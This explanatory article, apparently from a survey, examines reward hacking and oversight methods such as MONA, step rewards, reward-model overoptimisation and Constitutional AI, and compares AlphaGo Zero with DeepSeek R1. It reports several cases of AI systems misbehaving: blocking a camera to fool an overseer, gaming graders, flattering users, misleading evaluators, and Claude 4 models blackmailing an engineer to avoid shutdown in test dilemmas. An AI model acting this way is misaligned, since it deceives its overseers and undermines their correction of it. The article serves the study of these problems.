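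The third experiment used a grid on which a simple learner had to push one box into a hole. The task ended when a camera detected a box going in. The learner earned 1 for each box in the hole and lost 0.01 for each move, up to 50 moves. It could block the camera's view with one box, push the other into the hole undetected, and then push in the first as well. This would earn at least 1.5, even if the learner used all 50 moves, while the intended behaviour could earn at most 1.

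Here the researchers could vary how many steps ahead the learner optimised. With a horizon of one step, which is MONA, it pushed in one box as intended, but it blocked the camera more often as the horizon grew. When they made the overseer's forecasts less accurate, the learner needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with large errors they found a horizon that gave good performance without the exploit. They also started one learner from a policy that always blocked the camera, and training with MONA removed this behaviour. This shows that MONA changes what training rewards and does not only keep the learner from discovering the exploit.

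All three tests were small. The language models took only two steps, and in the grid the researchers calculated the approval from a policy that already had the right solution. A fourth experiment, in which two models bid against each other in a series of auctions, was inconclusive. The researchers expected ordinary training to produce collusion, but the bidders ended up competing normally, as they did under MONA.

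### Exploits that fit in one step

MONA does not prevent exploits that a learner can complete in a single step. In the coding experiment, the model could have written code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. This would have earned full reward immediately, and MONA would have reinforced it. Several of o3's exploits in METR's tests, such as redefining equality, could fit in one submission, and flattering a user takes only one reply.

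Designers can divide a task into smaller steps, and Farquhar and colleagues recommend using the largest step that an overseer can judge accurately. Choosing such a step gets harder as systems become more capable, because a very capable system might do serious damage within a step that looks short. MONA also does not guarantee that a model will avoid longer schemes. It removes one incentive for them, but the model may have learned such habits elsewhere, or may find a scheme whose first step earns reward for some other reason.

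### How much should the overseer know about the result?

In the safest form of approval, the overseer rewards a step only if it would help them finish the task themselves. This is very restrictive, since people can often recognise a good plan that they could not carry out. For most purposes, Farquhar and colleagues suggest a looser form, in which the overseer predicts how useful the step will be if the system carries on, but does not watch what the system does next.

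Better forecasts don't always make oversight safer. An overseer might use a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes, to estimate how well each loan summary will score. Traders could notice the clues to nationality in a summary and correctly predict a high score, and the overseer would then approve the summary without learning why it would succeed. At the extreme, an overseer who waits for the final result and rewards each step accordingly is doing ordinary reinforcement learning.

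The researchers tested a version of this in the loan task. They gave each summary to a second model that was no longer being trained, and based the summary's approval on how successful that model's decision was. The exploit came back, even though the learner was still optimising only one step at a time. The learner began to write summaries whose tone led the second model to favour Welsh applicants.

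Much of what researchers now call process supervision has this weakness. Step labels are expensive when people write them, and *PRO-Step* (2026) describes how later projects generated them automatically. In a common method, a model finishes the problem many times from a given step, and software scores the step by the share of attempts that reach the right answer. If eight attempts out of ten succeed, the step scores 0.8. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that for agents, whose individual actions are rarely clearly right or wrong, step quality has to be estimated from eventual outcomes in much the same way.

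In mathematics with a reliable answer key, such labels may do little harm. But in the sorting task, ten copies of an easy test would lead to a perfect score nearly every time, so this method would give the copies a very high mark. Farquhar and colleagues rule out approval of this kind because it in effect rewards the result, even though it is given at every step.

### Good plans that nobody understands

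Training a system on approval of each step blocks unexpected good strategies as well as bad ones. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would have made AlphaGo's Move 37 difficult, if not impossible, to learn.

The loss depends on the overseer's forecasts. If they were perfect, MONA would find the best possible policy. If the overseer instead forecast how well a human expert would do after each step, the learner would do at least as well as that expert by the same measure, and often better, because it could choose the most promising step each time. MONA can therefore do better than imitating the expert, but almost by definition it earns less measured reward than ordinary training. In January 2025, its inventors advised against using it on the systems of the time because they thought developers could still detect and patch those systems' exploits. This was before the 2026 incidents in which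 agents attacked real systems.

Farquhar and colleagues also warned that patching can make bad behaviour harder to detect if developers use the detector as a reward. Suppose a system that is meant to earn money starts sending malicious software, and a scanner catches it. Ordinary training against the scanner could teach the system to disguise the software instead of giving up the plan. They compare this to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. For a similar reason, developers generally avoid rewarding or punishing a model's written reasoning, because the model may learn to hide its bad intentions, and people could then no longer spot them by reading the reasoning.

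### Gaming the step reward

A reward model that scores steps is still a proxy, so a learner can exploit it. *VeriGate* (2026) reports that policies trained directly on such models can exploit their quirks to earn more reward without reasoning any better. These reward models also become less reliable on unfamiliar work. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that existing step-level reward models typically fail on problems harder than those in the two standard collections that Uesato's and Lightman's teams used.

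This can happen even when the step reward comes from human writing, as Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*. They trained models to compare two answers, write a critique of them and say which was better. With only two possible verdicts, a model can often guess correctly. Between 20 and 30 per cent of correct verdicts from leading models came with flawed critiques, such as one that complained about a trivial point and missed the real fault. In mathematics, where a lucky guess is much less likely, they found very few right answers with bad working.

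They therefore added a reward for critiques that resembled human critiques of the same answers. At first they measured recall, the share of the human critic's points that the model also made. The model learned to write a huge number of criticisms, since some were bound to match.

The researchers switched to a measure called F1, which also measures how many of the model's own points match the human ones. This worked at first, but with longer training the model began to repeat identical criticisms. Its critiques became extremely long and its reward for them rose, while its verdicts got worse.

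Repeating a point could raise a critique's score. Suppose a human critic makes two points, and the model makes one of them plus one that doesn't match. Half of the model's points match and it has covered half of the human's, so F1 is 0.5. If the model repeats the matching point and the scorer counts it twice, two-thirds of its points match and F1 rises to 0.57. In the main version of this reward, a critique earned the bonus only if its score was above 0.5, so a single repetition would be enough to earn it.

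Wang and colleagues responded by telling the scorer to check first for repeated arguments. They also withheld the bonus whenever the verdict was wrong, which made long training more stable. With these precautions, the step reward improved the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model's verdicts on all seven tests, by 0.4 to 3.2 percentage points. But people had to notice each exploit before they could block it. MONA would not have helped, because the model wrote the critique and the verdict in a single response.

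Some developers are trying to do without a learned judge. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* proposes using a program to check whether each step's output has the type that the designers declared in advance. This check needs no step labels, and there is no reward model to fool. It can confirm that a step returned a list of numbers, for example, but not that the list was the right one to produce.

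## How can human judgement itself be exploited?

Comparisons, demonstrations and approval of steps all replace a written score with human judgement. But human judgement is also a proxy for the intended goal. People approve of what looks good to them, and training reinforces what they approve of, whether or not it serves that goal.

In a simple example from 2017, OpenAI's simulated robot hand moved between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to be holding it. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help evaluators judge depth. The company acknowledged that the method performs only as well as the evaluators' intuition about what correct behaviour looks like.

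A reward model that predicted human choices perfectly would still have rewarded the robot hand, because the people judging it were wrong. In other cases people would judge correctly, but the reward model predicts their judgement badly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI, distinguishes these two sources of error and cites the robot hand as a case of human error. The distinction affects the choice of remedy, since a more accurate reward model does not correct people's own mistakes.

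### When the reward model gets people wrong

Gao and colleagues wanted to measure how far developers can optimise against a reward model before the results get worse. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model from the InstructGPT project instead, which they called the "gold" model, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to pick the better answer in each of many pairs, and trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on up to 90,000 of those choices. They then looked for answers that scored well on a proxy and checked how the gold model scored them.

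In some tests they used best-of-n, with the proxy choosing among answers from the starting policy. The true reward followed a simple curve:

true reward = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the starting policy's usual ones. The starting policy's average reward counts as zero. The number α sets how fast true reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly the proxy's errors then reduce it. For best-of-n, the KL divergence equals ln(n) − (n − 1)/n.

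With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, the curve gives:

| d | Answers drawn | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | About 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | About 147 | 1 |
| 3 | About 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | About 24 million | 0 |

True reward peaks at d = 2. By d = 4, the answer with the highest proxy score out of 24 million is, on average, no better than one picked at random. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

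Reinforcement learning gave a similar rise and fall, with ln(d) in place of d inside the brackets. It needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so the same KL divergence does not mean the same amount of optimisation under both methods. Adding a KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early. The penalty did not produce a better policy at any given distance from the starting policy, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

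Policies trained against larger proxies gained more true reward and lost it more slowly. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak true reward at almost the same KL divergence, so the larger policy did not seem to exploit the proxy sooner. This is some evidence that more capable learners do not always exploit a flaw more, though the comparison covered only two sizes.

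Methods that skip the reward model and train directly on human choices follow much the same curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by GPT-4's preferences and reports that the formula for reinforcement learning fitted these methods well. Correcting for answer length did not stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

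Developers now often use language models as judges, and the models being trained can exploit these too. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, describe training a small Qwen model to write short stories, which a judge marked against a fixed list of criteria. The reward climbed almost to its maximum, but the stories' win rate against the original model's did not consistently improve. Some stories also acquired stray symbols. In one, the opening sentence about a reporter breaks off into underscores, a plus sign and a hash where it should say how long she had been in the job. Motwani and colleagues attribute the symbols to reward hacking, but they give only one example and do not show that the symbols themselves raised the score.

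They report stronger evidence from models they trained on a single criterion, such as plot coherence. Over 200 training steps, the stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality improved for about 100 steps and then declined.

### Making the reward model harder to fool

The Pong player that learned only to avoid losing points showed why people need to keep comparing new behaviour. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate how much this helps. Suppose developers move a policy a total distance d from its starting point, but do it in k equal rounds and train a new reward model on fresh comparisons before each one. The final true reward then rises by:

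βd ln(k)

Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same gain, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from eight to 16. The gain is proportional to β because fresh comparisons correct the errors that appear when a policy reaches unfamiliar behaviour. They do not remove the ordinary noise in a reward model, which lowers α. This result comes from a calculation rather than an experiment, and it assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round. It cannot hold when the rounds become very short.

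Collecting more comparisons in advance also helps, but the returns diminish steeply. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived an upper limit on the improvement over the starting policy:

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

M is the number of comparisons, K is the KL divergence that developers allow, σ is the spread of true reward among possible answers, and p is the share of those answers that are relevant to a particular prompt. The smaller of the two quantities in the inner brackets sets the limit. If comparisons are scarce, letting the policy move further from its starting point brings no extra benefit and risks over-optimisation.

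If p is 0.5 and the KL divergence is not the constraint, 1,000 comparisons limit the gain to about 3.7 times σ, and a million limit it to about 5.3 times σ. A thousand times as much human work therefore raises the limit by about 41 per cent.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies trained on between 600 and 300,000 of its choices. The best true reward each proxy could deliver rose with the square root of the logarithm of M, as predicted, though a plain logarithm fitted several of the results almost as well. The pattern held when they added enough random noise to reverse about a third of the choices, but they did not test it with human choices. The theory also assumes that nobody uses information about the rewards to decide which answers to compare, so it doesn't limit what people could gain by examining the answers a policy has started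 to exploit.

Motwani and colleagues instead gave the judge a new criterion every 100 steps, before the gains from the previous one could turn into losses, and gave the newest criterion half of the total weight. The judge also compared stories with each other rather than scoring each one separately. A story's reward was the share of its rivals it beat, so the average reward stayed at one half, and the policy could not raise it by making every story look better to the judge.

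With this method, the stories kept improving for more than 1,000 steps. Three professional annotators, who each compared 500 pairs, preferred them to the original model's stories 70.5 per cent of the time. The annotators did not judge stories from the model trained on the fixed list, so their preferences don't show how much the changing criteria contributed. An automated judge preferred the new method's stories to the original model's in 73.9 per cent of cases, and preferred the fixed-list model's stories to the original model's in 57.5 per cent.

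Another common defence is an ensemble, which averages the scores of several reward models. If one model in five overrates an answer by 10 points and the others score it correctly, the average is only 2 points too high. But if all five learned the same mistake from the same human choices, averaging does not remove it.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, compared an ensemble with other defences. One of their tests measured sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users instead of telling them the truth, by checking whether a model abandoned a correct answer when the user disagreed. Another measured how often a model cheated on coding tests. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were:

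| Training | Sycophancy | Cheating on code | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 34.1% | 3.8% | 44.8 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 67.6% | 56.9% | 79.2 |
| With a KL penalty | 53.8% | 43.7% | 70.1 |
| With an ensemble | 49.8% | 40.6% | 66.9 |
| With a trained auditor | 36.4% | 18.4% | 78.6 |

Ordinary RLHF made the model much more helpful but nearly doubled its sycophancy. The ensemble removed about half of that increase in sycophancy, but also about a third of the gain in helpfulness.

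The auditor in the last row is a small network that takes the reward model's internal activity as input. Beigi and colleagues first trained a "hacker" policy to earn high scores from the reward model while avoiding detection by the auditor, and trained the auditor to detect the hacker's exploits. They then used the auditor in ordinary RLHF to scale down suspicious rewards. In the simplest version, if the reward model gives an answer 8 points and the auditor estimates a 25 per cent chance that it is genuine, the policy receives 2 points.

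This worked better than the other defences the researchers tried, but the largest model in the comparison had 8 billion parameters. They checked the auditor's examples of good answers against known measures of correctness, which many tasks lack. The auditor also stopped learning before the final training began, so a stronger policy might find tricks that the hacker had missed.

Existing reward models sometimes prefer a flawed answer to a sound one. In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,203 pairs of answers, each with a sound answer and a flawed one. For the legal and compliance questions, two lawyers prepared the sound answers, and a language model rewrote each one to introduce a single flaw while keeping the length and structure the same. Eight open reward models preferred the sound answer in between 67.5 and 84.1 per cent of pairs, where guessing would give 50. They did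 far worse than guessing on some flaws. For example, when the flawed answer left out necessary caveats, one model preferred the sound answer only 21 per cent of the time. The largest model, with 20 billion parameters, did worse overall than one with 3 billion.

Liu and colleagues then repaired the models without retraining them. A reward model scores an answer by multiplying its internal representation of the answer by a fixed set of weights. For the pairs that had fooled a model, the researchers calculated how its representation of the flawed answers differed from that of the sound ones. They then changed the weights so that this difference no longer raised the score. The edited models preferred the sound answer 21.1 percentage points more often on the targeted flaws, and did about as well as before on the rest. But someone has to identify a flaw before it can be removed, and a policy in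 training may find one that nobody has identified.

### When people approve of the wrong answer

None of these repairs helps when the reward model correctly predicts what people will approve of. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

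In its first explanation, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o / OpenAI News 2025* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In a fuller explanation, quoted in part by the software developer Simon Willison, OpenAI said the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. Its early assessment was that together these changes might have tipped the model into sycophancy. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, adds that the new reward weakened the influence of the other reward models.

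A thumbs-up records that a user liked a reply when they rated it. Someone who is angry with a colleague may sincerely like a reply that takes their side, but regret a week later what it encouraged them to do. Inspecting the reply more closely would not correct this judgement, because the information that would change it does not exist yet.

OpenAI's checks before release had a similar weakness. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but nobody had told them to look for sycophancy. The company also ran A/B tests, which give different users different versions and compare their immediate reactions, and it released the model because the results were good. Such tests are unlikely to reveal a fault that comes from rewarding those same reactions.

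Flattery is partly a matter of taste, so it is hard to measure how often users were wrong to approve of it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), by Wen and colleagues, measured human error on tasks with known right answers. People judged whether a language model's answers to questions and its computer programs were correct, before and after the model went through RLHF.

RLHF made the answers more convincing without making the model better at the tasks. On question answering, evaluators' error rate rose from 42.9 to 58.5 per cent with a task-specific reward, and from 40.8 to 48.2 per cent with a general reward model. An error rate of 58.5 per cent is worse than chance if each judgement is simply right or wrong. Evaluators also became much more likely to accept wrong answers, and on question answering they were more often completely certain when they did. On the programming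 task, they made the additional mistakes mostly with fairly high confidence rather than certainty.

An invented example shows how this misleads developers. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, and evaluators approve all the correct answers and 20 of the wrong ones. Its approval rate is 70 per cent. If training makes the wrong answers more persuasive, so that evaluators approve 30 of them, the rate rises to 80 per cent. The developers see an improvement, but the model still gets half the questions wrong.

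Nobody trained the model to deceive, but when persuasive wrong answers earn the same reward as right ones, training reinforces both. Wen and colleagues also found that models trained on the true measure of correctness misled people far less often when they were wrong, which suggests that flaws in the training reward caused most of the effect.

### Helping people to judge

The white lines worked because they gave evaluators information that the video had left out. Someone evaluating a long program or a legal argument may need to know which line to look at or which claim to check. In 2018, Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling, in which people train AI systems to help them evaluate other AI systems, and use those helpers to supervise harder tasks. Gao and colleagues mention it as a step towards reducing human error, but add that it has theoretical limitations.

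The help could be a critique, in which a model lists the faults it finds and a person checks them. Another proposal is debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers and a person decides between them. Both rely on a specific objection being easier to check than to find. A person who would need an hour to find a bug in 2,000 lines of code might confirm it in a minute once a critique has identified the line. Debate also gives each model an incentive to expose the other's errors.

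Some evidence suggests that judging can be easier than producing. Motwani and colleagues had Qwen models write several stories for the same prompt and choose the best by comparing them in pairs. A separate judge preferred the chosen stories to ones the model had written in a single attempt, and the advantage grew with the size of the model and the number of stories. But nobody had optimised these stories to fool the models choosing between them. In the work of Wen and colleagues, the answers came from models trained to win approval, which makes them harder to judge.

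Critics can also be wrong. Wang and colleagues found models reaching correct verdicts through flawed critiques. If developers train a critic by asking people which critiques they find helpful, it may learn to produce convincing objections instead of true ones, for the same reason that other models learn to produce convincing answers. If a critic finds real faults in 70 out of 100 wrong programs but also invents faults in 30 correct ones, people who trust it completely will throw out the 30 good programs along with the 70 bad ones.

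Developers therefore need to test whether a helper makes people's verdicts more accurate, using tasks whose answers are already known. They also need to repeat the test after training the policy against the assisted evaluators, since the policy may learn to produce errors that both the evaluator and the critic miss.

### From single cases to written rules

When evaluators judge answers one at a time, the rule behind their choices has to be inferred from the examples. Developers can instead state the rule and have a model apply it, an approach Anthropic introduced in 2022 as Constitutional AI. In the first stage, a model answers a prompt, criticises its answer against a written principle and rewrites it, then learns to imitate the revised version. In the second stage, a model compares pairs of answers according to the principles, and its choices train a reward model, much as human choices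 do in RLHF.

People can read and debate a list of principles, and changing a rule takes much less work than collecting thousands of new comparisons. A model can also apply the rule to far more cases than people could review. But a written rule has to cover situations its writers did not foresee, the same difficulty that led Christiano and colleagues to use comparisons. The problem is less severe for a model that understands ordinary language than it was for a formula based on a robot's sensor readings.

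Anthropic now also trains its Claude models to understand the reasons for their principles. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how the company responded after Claude 4 models misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues believe the main cause was that nearly all the safety training consisted of ordinary chat, whereas in the dilemmas the model acted as an agent with tools. Similarly, in the 2025 study, RLHF on chat prompts improved a hacking model's behaviour in chat but not as an agent.

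To reduce the misbehaviour, the researchers first generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained Claude Sonnet 4 to imitate the transcripts in which the model behaved well. This helped only slightly. Selecting transcripts with the preference model from Anthropic's RLHF worked even worse, probably because that model was poor at evaluating conduct in such situations.

They then generated new answers to the same kinds of dilemma, with an extra instruction that encouraged the model to think about its values. They removed the instruction before training, so the model trained on answers that showed good conduct and explained it. In another dataset, a user faced the dilemma and the model gave advice. The table shows average misbehaviour over three tests: blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

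| Added training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good conduct in similar dilemmas | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Good conduct with reasons | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| Good conduct with reasons, larger set | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Every example in the second row showed the right action, so the large improvement in the third row came from adding the reasoning. The advice dataset worked just as well, even though it looked much less like the tests and was about a twenty-eighth of the size of the largest set. It also produced the best overall behaviour on a broader automated assessment, which suggests that the model had learned more than how to pass three tests.

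Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows the danger of training a model on cases that closely resemble a test. Anthropic trained it on artificial dilemmas like those in the test, and its rate of blackmail fell almost to zero. But in situations unlike those in its training, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with newer methods.

For each answer in the advice dataset, Claude wrote a draft, reviewed it against the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should think and behave, and then rewrote it. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the final rewriting, misbehaviour rose from about 1 per cent to 19 per cent, so applying the written principles accounted for most of the benefit.

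The team also trained models on invented documents about the constitution and on stories in which AI systems behave admirably. With enough of this material, the rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning on tasks designed to discourage harmful behaviour. Teaching a model through documents does not always have the intended effect, however. Jose and Stastny's documents, which presented reward hacking as useful, made behaviour worse.

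When people guide training with written principles and explanations, they set general rules instead of judging individual cases. A model then interprets those rules in nearly every case, and its mistakes become part of the training data. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4 write the advice because the more capable Claude Opus 4 was more prone to the misbehaviour the project was trying to remove. If the model applying a principle has the same blind spot as the model in training, its review will not reveal the problem.

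A model can also satisfy the wording of a rule and miss its purpose, as Claude Mythos Preview did when it learned to earn a reward for honesty by adding disclaimers. Good explanations also do not prove that a model holds the values it describes. After the training on documents, models answered differently when researchers asked what Claude believed than when they asked what the model itself believed. This gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues found that models which answered questions about the constitution well also tended to blackmail less, so they had not simply memorised it. However, the researchers cannot rule out harmful behaviour in situations that their tests do not cover.

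All these results come from Anthropic's own models and tests. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that teaching a model the reasons for good conduct would stop it from learning to hack its reward when training tasks encourage hacking. They say developers still need a way to make the rewards themselves consistent with the constitution.

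## What does human guidance cost, and why is reward for results still used?

Human guidance takes time and money, and it can keep a system from finding methods its teachers would not recognise as good. AlphaGo, for example, would probably not have learned Move 37 if people had had to approve each step. Some researchers therefore prefer to give a system a clear measure of success and let it work out how to achieve it, and their best-known evidence comes from Go.

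### AlphaGo with and without human games

The version of AlphaGo that played Move 37 and beat Lee Sedol in 2016 first learned to predict the moves of human experts, then improved through reinforcement learning. A system that starts by copying people can therefore still surprise them if later training lets it move away from their examples.

In October 2017 DeepMind published a version that used no human games at all. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how AlphaGo Zero started with the rules and random moves, and learned by playing against itself:

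1. A neural network takes the board position as input. It gives each possible move a probability and estimates who will win.
2. A search uses these estimates to explore how the game might continue, with 1,600 simulations per move. It usually picks stronger moves than the network would alone.
3. The program plays the game to the end using the search. The winning side gets a reward of 1 and the losing side −1.
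4. Training adjusts the network to predict the search's moves and the winner. The better network then makes the next search stronger.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee, which DeepMind had trained for several months. After 72 hours and 4.9 million practice games, it beat that version by 100 games to 0.

That score exaggerates the effect of training without human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. Silver and colleagues found that two changes to the network's design each added about 600 points on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength. Together, they would give a lead of about 1,200 points, enough to win about 99.9 per cent of games, so the new design could explain most of the result.

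AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison. It used the same learning method and network design as AlphaGo Zero, but it also used human games and some hand-chosen features of the board. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it by 89 games to 11. The match doesn't show how much of the difference came from the human games and how much from the hand-chosen features.

In another test, the researchers trained a network of the same design only to predict human moves. At first it was much stronger than AlphaGo Zero, which was still playing at random. AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours, although the network trained on human moves remained better at predicting what professionals would do.

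AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several standard human corner sequences and later preferred previously unknown variations. It was slow to learn ladders, long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early. According to Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017), computer scientist Satinder Singh took the results as evidence that reinforcement learning can do much better than relying on human expertise. It clearly did in Go, but a program can play millions of games of Go in a few days, and the rules always identify the winner correctly.

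### DeepSeek's free and guided models

Two language models from the Chinese company DeepSeek provide the closest thing to a side-by-side comparison of free and guided learning on more varied tasks. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company made both from the same base model. R1-Zero learned to reason through outcome reward alone, while R1 also received human guidance.

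Unlike AlphaGo Zero, R1-Zero started from a model that had already learned from a huge amount of human writing. But DeepSeek gave it no worked solutions to imitate before reinforcement learning, because the researchers suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what it explored. A program rewarded it for reaching the right answer and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required places.

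For each question, R1-Zero wrote 16 answers, and the training algorithm compared each answer's reward with the average for the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. If four of the 16 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one is right, its advantage is about 3.9, so training reinforces a rare success much more strongly. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question.

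R1-Zero's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7 per cent. The model also began to write longer solutions, check its work and try alternative methods. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the preprint of the same work, reports that words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common. The reinforcement learning included no examples of this behaviour, though the human writing used to train the base model presumably contained plenty.

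R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read, and it sometimes switched between English and Chinese within one solution. The reward did not discourage this, because a correct answer received the same reward whether the reasoning used one language or two. The model was weak at tasks outside its training, such as writing and answering general questions.

### What guidance repaired and what it cost

To make R1, DeepSeek began with a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, based on methods that its unguided model, R1-Zero, had found. R1-Zero solved problems, software kept the solutions that were correct and readable, and annotators rewrote some of them in a natural, conversational style. A language model then rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results.

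After learning to imitate these examples, the model went through more reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards. DeepSeek added a reward for language consistency, equal to the share of words in the intended language. Ignoring the reward for format, a correct solution would earn 2 if all its words were in that language and 1.7 if 70 per cent were. A wrong solution entirely in that language would earn 1, so the correct solution in mixed languages would still score higher.

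DeepSeek then trained the model on about 800,000 more examples, including about 600,000 correct solutions that the model had produced. A final round of reinforcement learning combined automatic checks with reward models for helpfulness and safety. The table gives scores at four points in this process, all as percentages except the programming rating.

| Test | R1-Zero | After imitating the rewritten examples | After more reinforcement learning | Finished R1 |
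|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| Chinese mathematics olympiad | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
| Programming contests (rating) | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 2,029 |
| Following instructions | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 83.3 |
| Wins on general requests | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 87.6 |

Imitating the rewritten examples made the model much better at following instructions but lowered its AIME score by nearly 19 percentage points. Guo and colleagues attribute the drop to the small number of examples. Later training more than made up for the drop, and R1 finished well ahead of R1-Zero in programming contests. However, R1 remained behind R1-Zero on the Chinese olympiad and the science questions.

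These results show that a guided model can recover most of the ability it loses, but we can't tell from them how much guidance limits ability, because R1 also had more training than R1-Zero and a wider range of tasks. Some of the gain in the last row may reflect preferences shared by two language models, because one judged the answers and DeepSeek trained the helpfulness reward model on the other's preferences.

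DeepSeek tested the language reward separately on a smaller model with 7 billion parameters. Without the reward, the model's mixing of languages got steadily worse during training. With it, the model kept to one language, so people could follow its reasoning. It did about as well in mathematics and slightly worse at coding.

Readable reasoning can still mislead users. DeepSeek had the model reason in the first person because users found this more engaging, but it acknowledges in its preprint that the style may lead them to trust the model too much. It attributes the lifelike style mainly to its own design choices and warns against treating the style as a sign of human-like intelligence.

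### Why automatic checks spread

Labour and computing cost about the same in the 2017 experiments, when people judged clips lasting a second or two. Judging long mathematical solutions would be far more expensive. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 answers per question, or about 5.3 million answers. At five minutes per answer, human marking would take about 444,000 hours and cost roughly $3.2 million at the US minimum wage. According to DeepSeek, the computing for R1-Zero cost $202,000, and the whole run took about 198 hours.

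A reward model would need far fewer human judgements. But Guo and colleagues had seen models exploit reward models during large-scale training, and retraining the reward models would have made the process more expensive and complicated, so they used none for reasoning tasks.

Automatic checks also have to be quick to be useful. DeepSeek did little large-scale reinforcement learning on software engineering because evaluating each attempt took too long. R1 was not much better at this work than DeepSeek's earlier model.

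A program that compares a number with the right answer also gives no extra credit for length, confidence or flattery, all of which can sway people and the reward models trained on their choices. When DeepSeek trained a model against its helpfulness reward model, the reward kept rising while performance in programming contests fell. The company therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final round's 1,700 steps. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that this was feasible because the earlier stages had already made the model's reasoning robust.

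People still have to build the checks. The original tests for thousands of programming-contest problems were not public, so DeepSeek had a language model write programs that generated new ones. The researchers threw out tests that rejected solutions known to be correct, then selected remaining tests that caught solutions known to be wrong. The tests therefore depended on earlier programmers' work and might miss a kind of error that none of them had made. Anthropic struggled to vet its training environments as fast as it produced them, which shows that automating the marking of answers can leave people with the extra work of checking the graders.

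The success of automatic checks also affects what models become good at. Motwani and colleagues cite an estimate that 56.4 per cent of language model use is open-ended, including writing, advice and explanation. These tasks have no answer key. They add that the gap between models' performance on open-ended tasks and on checkable ones has widened as reinforcement learning has grown.

### The argument for learning from experience

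*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) uses these results to argue generally against relying on human data. David Silver led the AlphaGo work, and Richard Sutton is one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning. They argue that developers have used up most of the human data that could improve a strong system, or soon will, and that this data cannot include theorems and inventions nobody has come up with yet. AlphaProof, a DeepMind program for proving theorems, started from about 100,000 formal proofs, mostly written by human mathematicians, and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. It later reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

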